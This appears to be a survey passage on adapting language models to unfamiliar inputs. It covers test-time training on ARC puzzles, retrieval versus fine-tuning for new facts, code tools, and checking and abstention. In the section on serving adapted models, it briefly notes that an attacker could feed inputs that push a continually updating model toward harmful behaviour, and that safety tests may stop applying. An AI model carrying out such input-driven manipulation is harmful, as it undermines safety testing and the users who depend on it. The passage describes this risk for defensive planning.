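- It can miss errors that the model makes confidently. If the correct label for a familiar kind of image changes, uncertainty need not rise at all.
- Uncertainty worked poorly for methods that adapt only the last layer. For two of these, the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's typical features gave tighter bounds.
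- It averages over the whole period since deployment, so a late failure takes longer to show up. Suppose the error rate is 20% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 90%, and the alarm threshold is 25%. Even with no statistical margin, the average does not cross the threshold for another 770 steps.

A team could shorten that last delay by restarting the average at each reset, but it would then have to divide the allowed false-alarm risk among the restarts.

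### Keeping several hypotheses

Monitoring can detect that adaptation has failed, but it can't identify the right update, and the unlabelled data may not determine it either. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO five times on zoom-blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, so entropy would have been a poor basis for choosing among the runs.

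Entropy stays the same when two classes swap probabilities, so two adapted models can be equally confident on every image and still give different answers on some of them, a problem called *underspecification*.

Their method keeps three copies of the normalisation parameters, while all the other layers stay frozen and shared. Each copy adapts to the stream with its own optimiser settings, and the system averages the three predictions. To stop the copies from converging on the same solution, a penalty pushes them apart. In its main version, training minimises

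average entropy of the copies + λ × average of ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ over pairs of copies

where gᵢ is the gradient of copy i's entropy with respect to the image, and λ is 0.3. The penalty is high when two copies are sensitive to the same changes in the image, so it encourages them to rely on different features. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the inner product, which would reward agreement, contrary to the paper's description.)

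| Network and stream | DeYO | Three copies | Three copies with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one image at a time | 60.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Transformer, mixed corruptions | 57.1% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| ResNet, changing class frequencies | 41.7% | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| ResNet, mixed corruptions | 31.4% | 33.1% | 34.4% |

For the transformer, averaging three copies accounts for more than half of the gain, and the penalty adds about one point. On zoom-blurred images, three copies without the penalty scored 47.2%, above the best of the five single runs. For the ResNet on mixed corruptions, however, SAR scored 38.1%, better than any version of the new method.

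Averaging doesn't help when all the copies fail together. On foggy images with changing class frequencies, three copies of the ResNet scored 1.4%. The penalty raised this to 15.8%, still less than half the unadapted model's accuracy. Inference also takes about three times as much computation as with one adapted model. Shamsi and colleagues found that using more than three copies added little.

### Training on a puzzle's own examples

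Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to the test grid. Solvers usually have two attempts, one of which must get every cell right. Each task has its own rule, often a new combination of familiar ideas such as symmetry, counting and filling shapes.

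Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, fine-tuned Llama language models on synthetic puzzles, then trained them further on each test task's own examples. They build the training set for a task as follows:

1. Take one example pair as a practice question and put the others in the prompt, as in in-context learning. Repeat this for every pair.
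2. Shuffle the order of the pairs in the prompt.
3. Rotate, flip or recolour all the grids in a practice task in the same way, which gives a new task with a similar rule.

With four example pairs, the first step gives 4 practice tasks. Using all six orders of the other three pairs raises the total to 24, and applying the eight rotations and reflections of a square raises it to 192. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per task.

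The system then trains a separate *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added parameters, for each task and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It solves several rotated and flipped versions of the test puzzle, reverses those changes in the answers, and chooses the final answer by vote.

On 80 tasks, this raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 5% to 29%. (The paper gives these as percentages, but its figures for the effect of each component fit 5 and 29 tasks, which would be 6% and 36%.) Removing one component at a time had these effects:

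| Change | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| No rotations, flips or recolouring | 55% |
| Training on single pairs, with no examples in the prompt | 38% |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 24% |
| No training on the answers to the examples in the prompt | 10% |

How the system uses the examples therefore matters a great deal. Training on single pairs gives the model the same correct answers but does not train it to infer a rule from examples. The transformations also add the designers' knowledge that a rotated puzzle is still valid, which the examples do not contain.

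An 8-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 public evaluation tasks rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The higher score also reflects the voting, so updating the weights may not account for the whole gain. The method scored 53.0% when applied to BARC, another group's fine-tuned model. Adding BARC's program synthesis, in which a model writes code for the rule and runs it, raised this to 61.9%, slightly above the average human score of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a set that ARC's organisers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden tasks are further from the training data, and note that Llama may have seen the public tasks in pretraining.

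BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because the method used no transformations or voting there. With ten examples per task, in-context learning scored 50.5%, while training on those examples and then also placing them in the prompt scored 57.8%. Accuracy rose by at least 2 points on 12 tasks and fell by at least 2 points on two others. One of those two was evaluating true-or-false expressions, a task that takes several exact steps, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The models answered without chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the examples works better than reasoning about them at length.

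### ARC results in late 2026

ARC now has two successors: ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports competition results from 4 December. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen's system led with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning systems run offline, without calling a commercial model. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation together, so the scores don't show how much changing the weights contributed.

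Systems with frozen weights have made large gains on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score of a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. The paper's own system has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, the system scored 99% on the public games without changing the weights.

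Simpler changes to the set-up also had large effects. GPT-5.6 improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward its own notes (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with a different connection to the model, called a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026).

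In these games, a player learns much of what it needs to know from its own earlier moves. A model that can keep and organise a record of those moves may have little need for gradient steps.

### The cost of changing weights during use

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measured how much training TTT involves for two small networks, VARC (18 million parameters) and TRM (7 million). Both train separately on each of the 400 original evaluation tasks and reset after each one. A typical task has three example pairs, and the networks saw transformed versions of them either about 15,000 or about 300,000 times.

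| Training on each task | GPU time per task | Pairs seen |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 1.5 to 2.7 minutes | 15,300 |
| High budget | 22 to 30 minutes | 300,300 |

The high budget gave better scores in every comparison, with a median gain of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. VARC's gain amounts to about 25 more solved tasks out of 400, using roughly 7 GPU-hours per additional task solved. Pretraining could replace some of this computation for TRM, whose best score was 19.6% without pretraining and 37.5% with it, compared with 35.5% and 40.0% for VARC. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

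Training on all the tasks at once is far cheaper. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. This took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost about 0.17 cents per evaluation task. The same approach scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It also requires all the test tasks before training starts, so it suits a competition but not a service whose users are waiting for answers.

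Serving an adapted model is harder than serving a fixed one. A provider can normally answer many users' questions in one batch with a single copy of the weights. With TTT, each task needs its own adapter and, during training, memory for gradients. Hübotter and colleagues found that even with LoRA, the largest model they could train on a 24-gigabyte graphics card had 7 billion parameters.

If parameter changes carry over between inputs, the answer to a question can depend on what earlier users asked. To reproduce a disputed answer, the provider must have stored the parameters from that moment, or the whole sequence of inputs and random seeds. One user's private data may influence another user's answers, and an attacker could submit inputs chosen to push the model toward harmful behavior. The results of safety tests on the original weights may no longer apply to the current ones.

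Resetting after every task avoids most of these problems, but the system must then repeat the full training for each task. A provider that needs changes to persist can limit the damage by updating only a few parameters, keeping separate adapters for separate customers and saving a version to return to. To use the monitor described above, the provider must also store the 1,000 labelled examples and run the model on them after every update. If images arrive one at a time, the model must process 1,000 extra images for each one a user submits.

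## Comparisons of retrieval, tools and fine-tuning on new knowledge

Unlike an ARC puzzle, a question about last week's news comes with no solved examples, so the system needs another source of facts. A developer can train the model on articles about the events, or leave the model unchanged and have the system search the articles when a user asks a question.

### Questions about events in 2024

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States in 2024. The pretraining data of all three models they tested ended before that year. To make the questions, they cut Wikipedia's descriptions of the events into 200-token passages and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions per passage. Each question has four options, so guessing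 scores 25%.

| Model | Unaided | Continued pretraining | RAG | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

In *continued pretraining*, the model learned to predict the next token of the articles. The RAG system searched the articles and put the four best passages in the prompt. The supervised models were trained on question-answer pairs and tested without passages.

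The last column does not show that weights store new facts better than retrieval supplies them. The supervised models were trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, but both sets came from the same short passages, so a test question may ask about a fact that a training question had already revealed. The supervised models also had a *classification head*, an extra output layer trained to pick the right option, while the other systems chose the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. A trained head can learn patterns in how the questions were written, such as correct options being longer than wrong ones.

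Results on QASC, a set of science questions, also suggest that much of the gain came from learning the task. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the physics questions from 35.4% to 80.6%, even though little of the physics was new to the model. A fairer test would be to train the head on questions about other events, or to give the supervised models the retrieved passages too.

The comparison between continued pretraining and RAG is more informative because both used the same articles and the same way of answering. Continued pretraining added 4 to 7 points and RAG added 38 to 43, although three worked examples in the RAG prompts may account for part of RAG's gain. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as broadly favouring RAG for specialised or less popular knowledge.

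### Restating the articles many times

Continued pretraining may do badly because each article states a fact only once or twice. As in the experiments with invented facts, models learn more when the training data restate the facts in other forms. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and 468 questions. It used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022. The model wrote free-form answers, which another language model graded, so no method had the advantage of a special answering head.

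Training on the articles alone improved accuracy modestly. Accuracy rose steadily as Abonizio and colleagues added up to 40 sets of rewrites. With rewrites in four styles, including questions and answers, the trained model was nearly as accurate as a RAG system that retrieved the best-matching article. That system was nearly as accurate as a model that always received the right article, but finding the right one among 117 is unusually easy. RAG was clearly less accurate when it retrieved five shorter chunks instead of a whole article.

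GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the rewrites, which could have biased the comparison in favour of training. But when Abonizio and colleagues left out the question-and-answer style, Llama-2's own rewrites worked about as well as GPT-4o's.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used far more text in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on as many as 700 million tokens of questions, answers and rewrites, which larger models generated from three collections of documents.

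| Documents | Model | RAG, no training | Training, no RAG | Training and RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical documents | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical documents | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial documents | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial documents | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

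Training alone beat RAG in five of the six comparisons, by 1 to 5 points, and combining them was best in all six. Practice at answering questions explains some of the gain. Adding questions about the medical documents to the rewritten stories improved accuracy on the stories, even though the documents and stories share no facts. The untrained models in the RAG column had no such practice, so this comparison has a milder form of the problem in the 2024 study.

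*SPA* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) shows how much training text a model can need to match one that has the right passage in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 31.3% of questions about 200 Wikipedia passages unaided and 91.4% with the right passage in its prompt. After training on about 120 million tokens of rewrites of the passages, it correctly answered 91.3% without a passage in its prompt. The rewrites were 4,000 times as long as the passages, which total about 30,000 tokens and would fit in a single prompt for many current models.

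The rewrites also have to vary. A competing method used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes them, but its rewrites became repetitive and accuracy levelled off at 74.2%. With so few facts, the obstacle is training the model to recall each fact however a question is worded, not the storage limit that Houliston and colleagues proved.

### When retrieved text is missing, irrelevant or wrong

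In all these comparisons, the RAG system searched a collection that contained the answer. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ordinary setup, giving Qwen2.5-7B the top three passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia. Retrieval raised accuracy from 18.0% to 36.7% on PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and things. On ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions combine several facts, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 26.0%, evidently because the passages misled the model on some questions it would have answered correctly without them.

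Irrelevant text can do the same. Abonizio and colleagues added retrieved news before questions from seven general tests of reasoning and common sense, and accuracy fell more than it did after almost any of their training methods. Searching only when the model doesn't know the answer could avoid this, but Tang, Li and colleagues warn in their 2026 review, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, that models are poor judges of what they know. Incomplete evidence can also lead a model not to answer. In *MC-Search* (2026), stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro often declined to answer when they received only one retrieved item.

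Even a relevant passage may not change a model's answer if it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. A model might read that Messi plays for Inter Miami and still answer Paris Saint-Germain. To measure this, researchers replace a name in a passage with a false one and count how often the model gives the false name. Following the passage, called *context faithfulness*, is useful when the passage is newer than the pretraining data and harmful when the passage is wrong, and the model may have no way to tell which.

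### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can search again if its first results are poor, but this doesn't always help. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with fixed pipelines, scoring how well each system ranked the relevant documents on a scale from 0 to 100. On financial questions and a forum about English, plain search averaged 45.5. A pipeline that rewrote the query and used a second model to reorder the results averaged 49.5, while an agent that could search again averaged 43.9. The agent repeated its search only 10% of the time, and about half the documents it then found were the same as before.

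The agent was better at rewriting queries, scoring 55.6 across four datasets, compared with 52.8 for a pipeline that rewrote every query in the same way and 50.3 for plain search. In *iAgentBench* (2026), having the model reflect on its answer after retrieval sometimes helped it connect scattered evidence and sometimes misled it.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a more serious failure in six recent models. The researchers used questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires many web searches, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Without search, the models solved 26.1% on average. They solved only 6.2% when they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the answer. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. Some of the drop may reflect caution, since a model that finds no support for a guess has some reason to abandon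 it. But the collection also contained misleading documents, which the researchers think drew models away from correct answers.

The search records help explain the result. More than half of the queries started from the model's own ideas rather than retrieved material. When agents retrieved supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

Such an agent can do well on an old benchmark by guessing the answer and then confirming it. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) notes that this becomes easier as models' training data become more recent. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts less than 90 days old. Without search, every model tested solved fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well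 do better.

### Training a model to search and read

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search. *ReSeek* (2025) includes results for Search-R1, a model trained this way on two question sets. Search-R1 averaged 34.2% over eight test sets, compared with 26.7% for RAG with a single search and 18.3% for Search-o1, which searches repeatedly without such training. Search-R1 also did better on question sets outside its training data, such as 2WikiMultihopQA, where it scored 41.4% and RAG scored 23.5%. The gap was only 2.2 points (3.4% and 1.2%) on questions about an invented world, where the model's memory could not help.

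Training can also improve how a model uses the passages it receives. As a control, Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues trained a single LoRA adapter on 400 examples, each consisting of a document, a question and an answer. They gave the models the correct passages for two sets of questions that require combining several facts. With the adapter, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 67.3% to 73.0%. Its accuracy without passages stayed at 20.3%, so the gain came from better use of the passages rather than new knowledge of the answers. Across three models and two question sets, the adapter raised accuracy in four cases, lowered it in one and made no difference in one.

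Developers can also include irrelevant documents in such training examples, so that the model learns to ignore them. None of this training helps if the search doesn't find the right document.

### Documents as temporary parameters

The main subject of the same study is *parametric RAG*, which gives the model retrieved documents as small changes to its parameters:

1. Before any questions arrive, the model rewrites each document once and writes three questions and answers about it.
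2. The developer trains a separate LoRA adapter for each document on this material.
3. When a question arrives, the system retrieves documents as usual and adds their adapters together.
4. The model answers with the combined adapter in place, and the system then removes it.

To test this on new facts, the researchers used a language model to help write 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, and gave each system the correct passages.

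| Model | No documents | Adapters only | Text only | Text and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

Adapters alone scored far lower than text, but combining the two scored 6 to 7 points higher than text alone. This recipe used only one rewrite and three questions, compared with thousands of rewrites per passage in *SPA*, so the adapters' low scores may be due more to the recipe than to storing documents in parameters.

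Earlier work rated adapters above text, partly because its scoring method penalised long answers. For example, on a question about what a singer fractured, "her nose" scored 1.0, while a correct ten-word sentence scored 0.33.

Some of the gain from combining text and adapters could come from general practice with documents and questions. The general 400-example adapter was the control for this. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 80% with text and document adapters, against 73.0% with text and the general adapter. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher with the general adapter, at 47.3% against 40.0%. The value of document adapters therefore depends on the model and the task.

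The combination also did better than text alone when some or all of the retrieved passages were irrelevant. In the test with false names, it followed the altered passages most often. The combination would therefore help a model use news that contradicts its memory, but it would also make the model more likely to repeat an error in a document.

A faster variant uses a second network to produce each adapter from the document, instead of training one for each document. On the 2025 news, it did no better than the model did without any documents. Its adapters for related and unrelated passages were almost identical, so they can't have carried much information about any particular document.

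### Calculation and code

How much tools help on unfamiliar problems depends on whether a suitable one exists. *ToolLibGen* (2025) tested libraries of tools built from earlier problems. Useful tools improved accuracy even on new problems, but a large, unorganised set did not improve it consistently because irrelevant tools interfered. Having the model write and run its own code did not always beat ordinary chain of thought.

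A model that uses a tool can also reach the right answer through weak reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025; Megagon Labs, ACL 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 competition maths problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient, each with and without a tool for running Python. Where the final answers were correct, GPT-5 judged which of the two solutions had fewer reasoning errors.

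| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Judge preferred the solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

On average, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the judge preferred the solution with code only 47.6% of the time. The paper's summary reports that accuracy rose by up to 19.3 points and that solutions without tools won up to 41.5% more often. The accuracy gain is from o4-mini, but the loss in reasoning is from GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly. The judge preferred the solutions with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the models that gained the most accuracy.

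Other measures show a more consistent decline. With code, all seven models left out more of the steps in the reference solution, though this measure also counts valid shortcuts as omissions. Arithmetic errors became rarer, while logical errors and unjustified assumptions generally became more common. In a typical case, a model asked for the minimum of an expression searched numerically and reported the smallest value it found, without proving that no smaller value exists. The answer was right, but the same approach could fail on a problem where the true minimum lies outside the range searched.

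Reasoning also got worse as the number of tool calls increased, perhaps partly because harder problems lead to more calls. The problems come from public sources and the models' training data are unknown, so the experiment does not measure the effect of distribution shift. All seven models are also older than current frontier models.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling the model to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning but lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Fine-tuning it on pairs of better and worse solutions improved how it used code at inference time. Accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones 58.2% of the time.

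### Updating an index or retraining

A RAG system can use a new document as soon as the developer adds it to the index. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) used RAG for a catalogue of live events because the catalogue changed between rounds of data collection. The researchers also wanted to check which entries the system retrieved, and a fine-tuned model has no separate retrieval step to inspect. Users may be unable to retrain closed models because they don't have the weights.

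Han and colleagues estimate the cost of their largest training run with the formula

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, M and N are the parameter counts of the model that writes the text and the model that learns from it, and D is the number of tokens. With M = 70 billion, N = 8 billion and D = 700 million, C is about 1.3 × 10²⁰. Three quarters of this goes on writing the text. An H100, a processor common in data centres, would need 18.5 hours at its advertised peak speed, and real runs take longer.

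By the same method, passing the original 1.6 million tokens of stories once through an 8-billion-parameter indexing model takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 13 seconds. Training therefore takes about 5,000 times as much computation as building the index.

RAG, however, uses more computation for each question. Han and colleagues' system retrieves 128 chunks, has an 8-billion-parameter model reorder them, and puts the best 8 in the prompt. If a chunk has 250 tokens, this adds about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per question, so training uses less computation overall only after about 240,000 questions. Without the reordering step, this takes about 4 million questions. If the documents change before then, the developer must repeat at least some of the training. Combining training with RAG, the most accurate option in that study, requires both the training computation and the extra computation for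 each question.

Repeated training can also weaken other abilities. Abonizio and colleagues found that scores on their general tests rose and then mostly fell as the number of training tokens increased. Han and colleagues mixed in 10% ordinary web text to limit such losses.

Parametric RAG avoids retraining the whole model, but it requires training a separate adapter for each document. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one adapter occupies 6.73 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for an index entry of 1,024 numbers. Adapters for a million documents would need nearly 7 terabytes. Parametric RAG should save time by shortening the prompt, but Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues report that under heavy use, loading and swapping adapters takes longer than processing the text.

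## Tests of verification and abstention on unfamiliar inputs

A system can check an answer from its parameters or from retrieved documents before giving it to the user. If the check fails, the system can try again or abstain. Either way, it has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the inputs where the model makes the most mistakes.

### How the main checks work

- *Majority vote*: the model answers the question several times, with some randomness, and the system returns the most common final answer.
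- *Best of N*: the model writes N solutions, a trained scorer rates each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest rating. A weighted version adds up the ratings of all solutions that reach the same final answer.
- *Verification questions*: the model drafts an answer, lists questions that would test its claims, and answers each question without seeing the draft. It then revises the draft wherever the two disagree.
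- *Exact checking*: a program tests the answer, for example by substituting it into an equation. For a formal proof, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

Voting helps when a model's errors are independent. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right on each independent try, the majority of 25 tries is right 85% of the time. But voting returns the model's most frequent answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model asked about Messi's team answers Paris Saint-Germain in 70% of tries and Inter Miami, the correct answer, in 30%. Taking the majority of 25 tries then lowers accuracy from 30% to less than 2%. If the wrong answers had been spread over a dozen clubs, Inter Miami would usually have won the vote.

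Verification questions have a similar weakness. They can catch a mistake in a long draft if the model gets the fact right when asked directly, but a model with outdated information about Messi will repeat it when answering the verification question.

For best of N, the scorer's reliability sets a limit. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and the scorer accepts a right solution with probability q and rejects a wrong one with probability p. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, show that as N grows, the chance of returning a right solution approaches

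q / (q + 1 − p)

With p = q = 0.8, this is 80%, however many solutions the model writes. The limit is lower on harder problems. If only 5% of solutions are right, it is 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95(1 − p)), or about 17%. An exact checker that never accepts a wrong solution does far better, because 64 tries include at least one right solution 96% of the time. The formula also assumes that the scorer's mistakes are independent. If the scorer always accepts a particular error, extra tries make that error more likely to appear.

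### Giving a small checker a tool

Kang, Jeong and Cho studied whether small language models can check their own solutions. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes up to 64 solutions to a maths problem.
2. For each solution, it writes four short programs that test the solution. The system runs them and discards the solution if none of them passes it.
3. A trained checker, which is another copy of the small model, rates the remaining solutions.
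4. The system returns the final answer with the highest total rating.

The small model learned to write these programs and ratings by imitating larger models. The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 difficult maths problems. A single solution was right 27.0% of the time.

| Check | 8 solutions | 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 38.8% | 45.8% |
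| Trained checker | 40.0% | 45.4% |
| Trained checker, used in two stages | 39.8% | 46.0% |
| Programs, then trained checker | 43.8% | 50.6% |

With 64 solutions, the trained checker did no better than a vote and used much more computation. It wrote about 4,400 tokens to check each solution, while the solutions averaged about 570. Writing and checking 8 solutions therefore took slightly more tokens than writing 64 and voting, and was less accurate. The gain in the last row comes from the programs, since a second stage of checking without them added almost nothing. With a different trained checker, which rates each step of a solution, the programs alone scored 52.4%, the checker alone 47.4% and the two together 53.2%.

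Kang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of memory. Suppose a model must judge statements of the form a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such statements, or about 2 billion when M = 1,000. Kang and colleagues argue that a nearly perfect checker must store an amount of information on that scale. A model with a tool that does the addition doesn't need to store any of the statements.

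This argument treats addition as a list of unrelated facts. A model that has learned the rule for carrying digits can check any sum without a table, so the proof does not show that small models need a tool. The proof's claim about tools is true almost by definition, because it assumes that the tool's verdict is always right. Kang and colleagues call the setting idealised. Their experiment on sums of three to ten three-digit numbers is better evidence. The 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate at checking longer sums, while a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the decline.

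The programs helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest of the five levels, where a reliable check would have been most useful. Programs can catch errors in calculation but will often miss a misreading of the problem. They can also be wrong. One rejected a correct solution because it didn't recognize that two algebraic expressions, written differently, were equivalent. With programs added, 77% of accepted solutions were correct, up from 62%, but the system accepted 74% of correct solutions, down from 78%.

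For questions about health, economics and history, Kang and colleagues replaced the programs with a search that retrieved three Wikipedia abstracts. This generally helped, but the results varied with the quality of the documents. They instructed the model to treat any claim that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted as correct, so it would accept an invented claim about a drug too new for Wikipedia.

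MATH500 comes from the same collection as the checker's training problems, so these results concern difficulty more than distribution shift. Proof checkers and Python interpreters apply the same rules to every input, so a shift doesn't make them less reliable. But a model must first translate the problem into code or a formal statement, and a shift can make that translation less accurate. A proof checker won't catch a translation error, because it accepts any valid proof, even if the statement proved is the wrong one.

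### Checking answers from an unfamiliar domain

A trained checker can also decide when a system should abstain. To evaluate this, researchers vary the confidence threshold below which the system abstains. At each threshold, they measure *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage.

Suppose a system answers five questions and, from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Answering only the first two gives 40% coverage and 0% risk. Answering three gives 60% coverage and 33% risk, and answering all five gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

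Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test on language models in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a small model by current standards, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, such as one about news articles.

The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Declining all unfamiliar questions would have discarded many correct answers, since the model answered more than 40% of the questions correctly on four of the five unfamiliar sets.

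Kamath, Jia and Liang then trained a small checker to predict whether each answer was right. Its only inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and a second dataset, which was different from the unfamiliar one used for testing.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
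| Same, with the second set added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Checker trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Checker trained on SQuAD and the second set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the checker on the second set helped more than training the model on it, and the benefit extended to a third domain. But the checker's ranking was still far from perfect, especially at 90% accuracy. The checker worked best when the two unfamiliar sets were similar, for example when both used text from web searches. None of the other sets helped much with HotpotQA's multi-fact questions.

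More computation at inference helped about as much as adding a checker. Kamath and colleagues ran the model 30 times on each question, with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged its confidence. At 80% accuracy, the model could then answer 57.5% of questions without a checker and 60.0% with one. When they had labelled examples from the test domain, adding them to the model's training data worked better than using them to train the checker.

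Some of the apparent errors came from the scoring. In one sample of 100 answers that the checker trusted but the scoring marked wrong, 62 were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected wording.

### Questions that call for abstention

Large language models write free-form replies, so they can abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for details or pointing out a problem with the question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for such a reply. They sorted the questions into six types:

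- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since pretraining
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

In one example, the model must say how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. Only the third type clearly involves a distribution shift, since a vet couldn't answer the prednisone question either. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model recognises that information is missing.

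Across 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models abstained about as well as smaller ones. On questions whose answers had changed since pretraining, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little.

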